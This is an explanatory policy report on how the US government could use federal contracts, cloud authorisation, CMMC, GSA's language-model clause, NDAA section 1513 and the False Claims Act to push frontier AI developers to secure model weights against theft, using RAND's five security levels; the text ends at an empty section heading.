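# Making federal contracts, computing access and partnerships conditional on security at AI developers

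## Why would a government bargain for security at AI developers?

No US federal law requires a private company to guard the AI it builds the way a defence contractor guards military secrets. The companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier developers, decide for themselves how much protection to pay for. But the federal government controls several things these companies want, including large contracts, land for data centres and the expertise of its weapons scientists and codebreakers, and it can attach terms to them. Under a security condition, a developer agrees to protect models or facilities in order to receive a federal benefit.

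### What a thief would get

The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture (the layout of the network before training), which they might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to US national security work, explains that stealing weights is valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both also took huge stores of data and much accumulated technique. The report estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

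If a model were stolen, its developer would lose its investment and perhaps its lead, and everyone else's losses would depend on what the thief did next. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but those controls don't bind someone with a private copy. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest model would help someone make biological weapons. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials had revealed by December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards, including some that protect financial systems and national security information.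 A stolen model could also help a rival state advance its own AI. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worry most about a developer that is close to automating AI research, because whoever stole its model could use the copy to build better ones.

Once a model leaks, nobody can take it back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of the time had leaked permanently.

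Weights are much easier to protect than research know-how. They form a single digital object, terabytes in size, so a company can track where copies go, and most of its staff never need to read them directly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) locates know-how in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can pass in a short conversation. It could therefore leak even if the weights were perfectly protected.

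### The five security levels

Most people in this debate use a scale from the 2024 RAND study to describe how well a company protects its weights. RAND's researchers catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, asked experts in government and industry which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and then worked out what it would take to stop them. Each security level (SL) on the scale includes everything in the levels below it.

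| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
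| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

The big step is from SL3 to SL4, where the attacker is a government rather than a criminal. At SL4 the company can no longer trust general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it has to give up a lot of convenience. RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim that such a system stops most top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They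 plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and a budget of up to $1 billion.

The upper levels are less certain than they appear in the table. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

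Developers in 2026 are well short of SL4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic conceded in August that its defences would not stop government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques.

### What a cleared contractor has to do

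The government already imposes strict security on thousands of private firms through the National Industrial Security Program. A company that needs classified information for its work must first be sponsored for a facility clearance by a federal agency or an already cleared contractor. For most agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and runs the firm. Key managers and every employee who will handle classified material need personal clearances, which require a background investigation and continuing checks. If foreign owners could influence the company, it must accept arrangements that keep them from classified information. In the strictest of these, the foreign owner hands its voting rights to cleared American citizens. Inspectors visit the firm, and it must report suspicious contacts, breaches and changes of ownership. If it falls short, it can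 lose the clearance and the classified work that depends on it.

All of these duties come from access to classified information. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and weights that a company trains with its own money for its own business ordinarily don't qualify. A frontier developer can therefore be a cleared contractor for one project while its commercial models stay on company systems that the programme doesn't cover. SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, calls for the kind of protection that Top Secret material gets, but no law gives the weights that status.

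A developer cannot easily copy the government's clearance system on its own. Thiergart and colleagues describe five tiers of private vetting. The top tier includes interviews of references and intensive monitoring, and they call it the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company can manage. They are not sure it is enough, and write that companies may have to seek the government's involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority.

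### Do developers underinvest in security?

The case for intervening at all rests on an argument about incentives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this argument in an early 2025 proposal on data centres, and it has two distinct parts.

One reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for better security weighs the cost against what it would itself lose in a theft. It has much less reason to count what a stolen model might do to a hospital network or a power grid, since most of that harm would fall on other people. So some protection that would be worth the cost for the country as a whole is not worth it for the company.

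Developers are also racing each other, and one that slows down to reach SL4 may fall behind competitors that do not. Mitch and colleagues add that developers may be put off investing in security if they think their peers are not doing the same. The obstacle here is carrying a burden that competitors do not. If every competitor carried it, none would lose ground to the others, though all might lose some to foreign companies that did not.

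Much of that burden is delay to research. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, so it can presumably afford guards and encryption, but it cannot recover lost research time so easily. Under the draft SL5 standard, each system that holds the most sensitive weights must stay in a single building, and any transfer too large for its deliberately limited outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

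The counterargument is that developers already have reason to protect their model weights without government pressure, because the weights are the most valuable thing they own. Mitch and colleagues also set out this argument. Developers have money, technical skill and reputations to lose, and several have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable. There is evidence that they act on this incentive. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on developers recruiting from the intelligence services, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a critical commentary from mid-2026, credits Anthropic with at least one measure from the SL4 list, a control that lets only approved programs run.

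The reply is more convincing for the lower security levels than for the upper ones. Commercial motives give a firm good reason to keep out thieves, extortionists and industrial spies, which takes roughly SL3 security. It is less clear that they justify the expense of SL4 and SL5. Even at the lower levels, the record is mixed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected users. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Gaining access is very different from stealing terabytes of weights, and neither case supports a conclusion about SL4.

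The incentive argument tends to overlook that a developer stuck at SL3 may be unable to go higher, not just unwilling. IFP itself names expertise as a problem alongside cost, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level. If ability is the obstacle, a bigger reward for good security will not be enough, and the government will have to supply some of the security itself: intelligence about attackers, staff vetting, and people who have defended secrets from a foreign intelligence service. In one way, this strengthens the case for a bargain, because the government can offer something that no other customer or landlord can.

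### Four things to trade

In a purchase, the most familiar exchange, the government gets the use of a model and can write security duties into the contract, while the developer gets revenue and a prominent customer. Anthropic, for instance, had a $200 million deal with the Department of Defense, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Unlike any ordinary customer, however, the federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules of the sale and acts as gatekeeper, as Tillipman (2026) observes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*.

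In the second exchange, the government offers land, power and computing. A single site for training frontier models may need as much as 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants, and IFP puts the average time to build a new transmission line at ten years. By IFP's figures, electricity costs only about 5% as much per year as the chips and the data centre around them, but it is costly to leave expensive chips idle for want of a grid connection. The main thing the government can offer is therefore speed, through federal sites, faster permits and help with financing power plants. In return, the companies that build there would make security commitments, which is the idea behind IFP's "Special Compute Zones".

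Research partnerships involve less money and more sharing of knowledge. Anthropic works with the national nuclear laboratories, whose scientists know things about weapons that no company can lawfully find out on its own. The developer gets the scientists' judgement and some scientific standing, and the laboratories get capable models and help using them. Some of this work may involve classified subjects, so the government has reason to set terms for how and where it happens.

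In a testing relationship, the developer lets officials examine a model, often before release. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments. The government learns about upcoming models. The developer gets a credential, since few agencies can judge a frontier model for themselves and Tillipman expects a tested model to look like the safer purchase. The developer also helps draft the terms and gains a good argument against compulsory testing.

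### Why a bargain suits this administration

On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, but acknowledged that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. A bargain is one of the few tools that fit both positions. A company that turns down the benefit takes on no duty, so officials can demand a lot without calling it regulation. They can often do this without Congress, because an agency that already has the power to buy software can put a security requirement in its next request for bids.

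The administration's executive order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, shows how sensitive the distinction is. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers give the government early access to models with especially serious capabilities, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. But the White House cancelled a planned signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, and the version Trump later signed cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Some of the objectors feared that voluntary review would turn into a licence. Tillipman thinks purchasing can produce much the same result less visibly, because an industry can organise against one visible rule far more easily than against terms scattered across thousands of solicitations and contracts. This is convenient for officials, but it also means that outsiders see the policy only in fragments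 and have trouble challenging it.

The drawback of this approach is limited coverage. Mitch and colleagues compared several ways of raising security at developers, including binding standards set by Congress and a scheme that would authorise developers for federal use. They rated the binding standards high for the security achieved. They rated the authorisation scheme medium, because it would reach only companies that want federal business and overly strict terms could drive those companies away. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, would prefer not to depend on the developers' consent. Developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Neuberger told the *Financial Times*.

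## What security do federal contracts already demand of an AI supplier, and is it delivered?

An AI company that sells to a federal agency takes on security duties through standard contract clauses. Most come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for nearly all federal purchases, or from an agency's own supplement to it. The Pentagon's supplement, the DFARS, is the most demanding. Officials wrote most of these clauses for firms that machine aircraft parts or process insurance claims, and each one protects some kind of government information. A supplier's duties therefore depend on which information reaches its computers, and hardly at all on how dangerous its product would be if malicious people obtained it.

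| Rule | What triggers it | What it protects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR basic safeguarding clause | Non-public contract information on the supplier's systems | That information | Usually nobody, though Pentagon suppliers assess themselves |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Sensitive unclassified defence information on the supplier's systems | That information | The supplier, with some government assessments |
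| CMMC | A Pentagon contract that names a CMMC level | The same information as the two clauses above | The supplier, while outside inspections are on hold |
| FedRAMP | An agency's use of a cloud service | Federal information in the service | An independent assessor, then an agency official |
| Classified-contract clause | A supplier's need for classified information | Classified information | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, for most agencies |

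### Rules for unclassified information

The FAR's basic safeguarding clause, 52.204-21, is the least demanding. It covers federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government supplies, or a contractor produces for it, under a contract. A supplier whose systems may hold such information must take 15 basic measures, such as limiting access to authorised users, scanning for malicious code and wiping old disks. These roughly amount to SL1 on RAND's scale, which is enough to stop amateurs. The clause doesn't apply to purchases of off-the-shelf products, and it's debatable whether a standard subscription to a hosted model is one. No inspector visits to check that the supplier has taken the measures.

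Pentagon suppliers face much stricter requirements under DFARS 252.204-7012, which applies to covered defence information. Most of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material, such as engineering drawings, that a law or policy requires people to safeguard. A supplier that keeps covered defence information on its own systems must meet the 110 requirements of Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected machines for 90 days, and include the clause in subcontracts that involve the same information. If it stores the information with an outside cloud provider, that provider must match the Moderate standard of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services.

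Suppose an Air Force engineer pastes a restricted maintenance manual into a hosted model. The developer's servers now hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the 110 requirements for protecting it apply to those servers, the logs and the staff accounts that can reach them. The model weights on those servers also get some protection, but they aren't CUI, which covers only information created or held by the government or on its behalf. The developer could therefore meet every requirement and still keep another copy of the weights on a research cluster that the contract clause doesn't cover.

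Even for CUI the trigger is unreliable, because it depends on officials labelling documents correctly. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that suppliers told the Pentagon in 2026 that its "inconsistent" marking was getting in the way of their work. The FAR doesn't yet have an equivalent clause for civilian agencies. A proposed rule would add one, and *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that helps businesses win military contracts, describes the proposal as moving toward a newer revision of the NIST standard.

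### CMMC and the suspended inspections

Under both clauses the supplier judges its own work. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's three-level scheme for checking that work. At Level 1, for suppliers with only basic contract information, the firm assesses itself each year against the 15 FAR measures. Level 2, for suppliers with CUI, uses the 110 NIST requirements. Depending on the contract, the firm either assesses itself or obtains a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years. SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap*, a vendor's guide, says a firm that falls short at Level 2 may file a plan to fix the gaps but must close them within 180 days.

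Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a companion standard that NIST wrote to counter advanced, well-resourced attackers, and the Pentagon's own assessors check compliance. It's the only unclassified tier aimed at the kind of attacker that RAND's scale covers only at SL4 and SL5. The Pentagon expected about 1% of its suppliers to need it.

The scheme was meant to take effect in stages. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, when contracting officers could start requiring self-assessments. Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect Cybersecurity Compliance Measures* (2026), a law firm's guide from spring 2026, gives the rest of the original timetable: Level 2 certificates from outside assessors starting on 10 November 2026, Level 3 a year later, and full implementation by 10 November 2028. The requirements would also apply to any subcontractor that processes, stores or transmits the protected information. AI developers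 are often subcontractors, because many agencies reach a model through a cloud company or a software integrator.

There were never enough assessors for this timetable. The Pentagon estimated that 35% of its suppliers would need an outside Level 2 assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). That is roughly 77,000 of the about 221,000 suppliers counted in the Pentagon's 2024 rule. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that only around 100 assessment organisations were available, so each would have had to assess more than 250 firms a year to keep up with a three-year cycle.

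On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements and every later milestone. In the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials blamed compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. That reasoning doesn't fit frontier developers, which can afford an assessor, but the suspension relieved suppliers of every size.

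The Pentagon carried out the decision through a class deviation, an agency's authorised departure from the standard acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) still allows programme offices to ask for Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments. Contracting officers must remove requirements for outside Level 2 certificates and all Level 3 requirements from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or routine modification, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains. Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements and the 72-hour reporting deadline. To enforce these rules, the Pentagon relies on self-assessment and a limited number of assessments by its own staff.

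The pause had no fixed end. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme, and Secureframe's *News Updates 2026* (2026) estimated that it would have about two more weeks to write its report. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that officials were reading more than 1,100 responses from industry, totalling over 10,000 pages. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A further revision of the class deviation started a rumour that the Pentagon had postponed CMMC until 2028, which Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* disputes. But the original date for requiring outside certificates, 10 November 2026, fell during the pause, so a defence supplier with CUI can still win work using a score it gives itself.

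### Cloud services and classified work

Most agencies use frontier models as cloud services, which generally need authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The provider first defines an authorisation boundary, which identifies the systems the security controls apply to. The number of controls depends on how much harm a breach would do: 156 for a Low service, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. An independent assessor paid by the provider tests the controls, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the file, so a single authorisation gives the provider access to much of the federal market. Afterwards the provider must keep reporting vulnerabilities and be reassessed every year. In 2025 the programme opened a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence,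 and it gave AI services priority.

FedRAMP is the only unclassified scheme in which outsiders routinely inspect an AI supplier. It also comes closest to protecting a model, because a hosted model's weights normally sit inside the system being assessed and share its controls. But this protection is a side effect, since FedRAMP sorts services by the sensitivity of the federal information in them. A model that could help build a weapon therefore needs only the Low baseline if agencies use it for nothing more sensitive than public web pages.

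The strictest clause, FAR 52.204-2, applies when a supplier will need access to classified information. It requires a facility clearance and inspections under the National Industrial Security Program, and a form attached to the contract specifies what the firm may handle and where. A developer that installs a model on a classified network follows those rules there. As with the other clauses, the level of protection depends on the government information involved.

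### GSA's clause for language models

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, drafted a clause specifically for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It went through three versions in about eight months.

GSA's original text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was dated February and would have gone into every contract for AI capabilities. It would have required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep government data separate, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). In June GSA narrowed it to large language models that process government data and changed the title to match. The June draft defined government data as everything the government submits to the model and everything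 the model generates under the contract, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The June draft's duties extended to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those that were not party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). More than 75 comments came in over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement for "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia also wanted the duties to apply to fewer companies. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

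GSA largely accepted that. At the end of September it added the clause to RGO-2026-01, the memo that records its departures from its own regulations, as a class deviation effective on 19 October 2026. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, including by modifying existing contracts. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if a contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems.

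A contractor under the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. It must use best efforts to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and must show compliance through its subcontracts, attestations and records of its checks. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, and the contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

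The flowdown, the part of the clause that the main contractor must pass on to subcontractors, now covers only subcontractors that handle government data. If an integrator runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's prompts, the developer may have no duties under the clause.

Neither Wiley nor Will describes any term that obliges a contractor to protect model weights, and the GSA clause probably doesn't contain one, because it is designed to protect government data. The final definitions exclude a contractor's background data, including intellectual property it developed independently, from the model outputs that count as government data, and a developer's commercial weights are presumably background data. The definitions of fully open and open-weight models do mention model parameters, but anyone can download those models' weights. If a thief copied a developer's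 weights without touching the government's prompts, the theft may not count as a violation, so the developer might never have to give the 72-hour notice.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported in October that some earlier commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, in which advocates of weight security could press their case. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 already orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, but does not bind GSA.

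### What happened when suppliers graded themselves

The Pentagon created CMMC because it no longer trusted its suppliers' own assurances. It had required firms with CUI to meet the NIST standard since the end of 2017, but they "only had to self-promise", according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. In 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare, including plans for a new missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network.

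The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that some contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords on their networks, and some had left known vulnerabilities unfixed. The Pentagon did not know how much of its information contractors held, so it could not tell whether they were protecting it. A further report in late 2023, based on five audits since 2018, found that much of the problem lay with the government, whose contracting officials had no process for verifying that suppliers complied.

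From November 2020, many suppliers had to score their own security and enter the result in a Pentagon database. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so a firm that meets none scores −203. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors, 87% reported a score below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and stood to gain from low scores, but the contractors reported their own scores and had little reason to understate them.

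CMMC was slow to reach contracts. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, published a five-level version in 2020 and cut it to three levels in 2021. The rule establishing the programme took effect on 16 December 2024, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued the companion rule for contracts the following September. Ten months later, the department suspended the part involving outside inspectors.

Davies defends the pause by arguing that a certificate records only a firm's security on the day of the assessment. "Compliance doesn't equal security", Davies told a conference in September, and the Pentagon wants to replace the certificate with something continuous. More than half of those who answered its request for information favoured the pause. Davies also complained that CMMC deals only with data and doesn't cover keeping a factory line running under attack. The programme doesn't protect AI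 models in their own right either.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors, told the Pentagon that there is no substitute for outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed. Its members' business depends on outside verification, but the inspector general, who had no such stake, had found much the same.

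There is good evidence that self-assessment alone doesn't work, but much weaker evidence on whether CMMC would have worked better. In December 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no outcome measures to show whether certification improved security, and outside certification was never a general requirement for long enough to produce a record. The audits covered conventional defence contractors. Frontier developers have more money and security engineers, and may do better on the same 110 requirements, but outsiders can't check this in the Pentagon's database because the Pentagon doesn't publish the scores.

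### How a false score becomes fraud

With outside certificates suspended, the main deterrent to a false self-assessment is the threat of a lawsuit. The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty that in 2025 ran from about $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. In October 2021 the Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to use the act against contractors who misrepresent their security.

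The false claim in such a case is usually an ordinary invoice. A supplier tells the government that it meets a security standard, through a score in the database or a signed certification, and then bills for its work. The invoice can be false because the supplier expressly certified something untrue. It can also be false by implication, if the supplier describes what it delivered but omits its failure to meet a requirement that mattered. If the supplier won the contract by lying about its security, every invoice under that contract may count as a false claim.

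The government must then prove knowledge, which includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance but not an honest mistake. A manager who signs a score without asking how it was calculated is therefore taking a risk.

Materiality is harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a violation must be capable of influencing the government's decision to pay, and that regular payment in full by officials who know about the violation is strong evidence against materiality. This gives contractors a defence, since the Pentagon has long known that many suppliers fall short of its security requirements. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, used it when its former cybersecurity director sued, arguing that it had told its customers it was not fully compliant. In 2019 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because the plaintiff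 alleged that the company had disclosed only part of the problem. The company settled in 2022, soon after the trial began.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a security score of 104 out of 110 to the Pentagon. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. It didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. It kept billing in the meantime, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

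| Supplier | Year | Paid | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance to win and keep contracts |
| Verizon Business Network Services | 2023 | $4.1 million | Missed required controls on an internet service for agencies |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Missed NIST requirements on 15 contracts and misstated when it would meet them |
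| Health Net Federal Services | 2025 | $11.3 million | Falsely certified its security each year on a military health contract |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a false score in the database |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant internal system on 29 contracts |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities |
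| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a score that did not describe any real system |

A settlement isn't a court finding, and several of these suppliers denied liability. The Illumina case is the closest to an AI developer's position because it concerned the security of the product, not just of the government's files. The Justice Department alleged that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in.

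Whistleblowers brought many of these cases. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, normally 15 to 25% if the government takes over the case and up to 30% if it doesn't. Aerojet's former cybersecurity director received $2.61 million. Rewarding whistleblowers suits this problem because the people who know that a security score is false usually work for the supplier, and a frontier developer employs many engineers who could tell.

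The sums are still small for a company of that size. The $9 million that Aerojet paid is less than an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. In theory, a developer could owe three times the full value of its contract, which would be $600 million for a deal like Anthropic's $200 million one. But the government has to show what it lost, and that is difficult when the product worked and nobody can prove a theft. Delay to research could easily cost a developer more than any of the settlements in the table, so the money alone may not be enough to make it slow down, but losing federal business might be.

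The False Claims Act also punishes only broken promises. If no contract requires a developer to protect its model weights, it can guard them badly and still bill the government without submitting a false claim.

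## How could a contract protect the model weights themselves?

A contract can protect model weights only if one of its terms covers them. In section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act, Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to write such terms. The level of security they require has to match the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole the AI or tampered with it, whereas older clauses base a supplier's duties on how sensitive the government's information is.

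### What Congress ordered

The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires, including their weights. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the framework to address theft, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework must also address insider threats, but the text on these mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce, while most of the people who can reach a developer's original weights work for the developer.

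As far as feasible, officials must draw on NIST's existing publications and build the framework as an extension of Pentagon schemes such as CMMC. CMMC's outside inspections are suspended, so a tier for model-weight security added to it now would rely mostly on suppliers assessing themselves.

Congress told the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems, the ones likely to interest attackers most, and to identify them using risk assessments and threat reports. The act sets no threshold for capability or computing power, so officials decide which models qualify.

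The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". National security systems are government computer systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. The standard is vague, because agencies protect some of these systems better than others and "similar" is itself imprecise. Mitch and colleagues give an example of security tiers for AI that pairs data from national security systems with SL4 on RAND's scale, and Secret and Top Secret data with SL5. If the Pentagon read the act that way, its top tier would be at least one level above where press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

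The framework does not bind any company by itself. To make contractors follow it, the Secretary has to amend the DFARS or "take other similar action". The rules must fit each company's task as closely as practicable, so a firm that only stores a model could have lighter duties than the one that trained it.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must weigh how much they would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce risk. Congress gave no formula for this, but it said the benefits include those to national security and US technological leadership, not just those to the Pentagon. An official who applied the test carefully could therefore justify more protection than a developer would buy for itself.

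An official in a hurry could use the same test to justify requiring very little. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as the greater danger. They think the Pentagon will probably favour speed, and that Congress may have to check persistently that the weighing is rigorous. In June, a presidential memorandum added to the pressure by giving defence and intelligence officials 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

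### Progress by late 2026

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes this and adds that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence authorisation act, then took years to finalise. The only fixed date in section 1513 was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon owed the congressional defence committees a status update, which didn't have to be public. In July, Basumallik and colleagues mentioned neither the update's delivery nor a draft rule, and they listed the framework among the things to watch over the rest of the year.

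Other parts of the same act could supply some of the content. A companion provision gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as tampering and the extraction of models, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The top tier needs that kind of advice, but guidance isn't binding until a contract refers to it.

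The next authorisation act, for fiscal 2027, was unfinished in the autumn. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's remained stalled, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

Several members of Congress have proposed additions, mostly about insiders and reporting. Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff and controlling access, but it expressly lets them ignore the advice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in June, would require contractors to report AI incidents. The reports would have to state whether anyone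 had accessed or altered model weights, according to *S4656*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks put forward a more detailed bill (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon how they secure their models and who has access to the weights, and to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. Banks also told Fox about bipartisan language for the authorisation act that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats (*Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*).

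The bill would require Pentagon suppliers to report a theft of model weights alone, which GSA's clause doesn't require. It wouldn't make them guard the weights any better, but a company that lied in its regular certifications about who could access its weights could be liable under the False Claims Act.

### RAND's design for every agency

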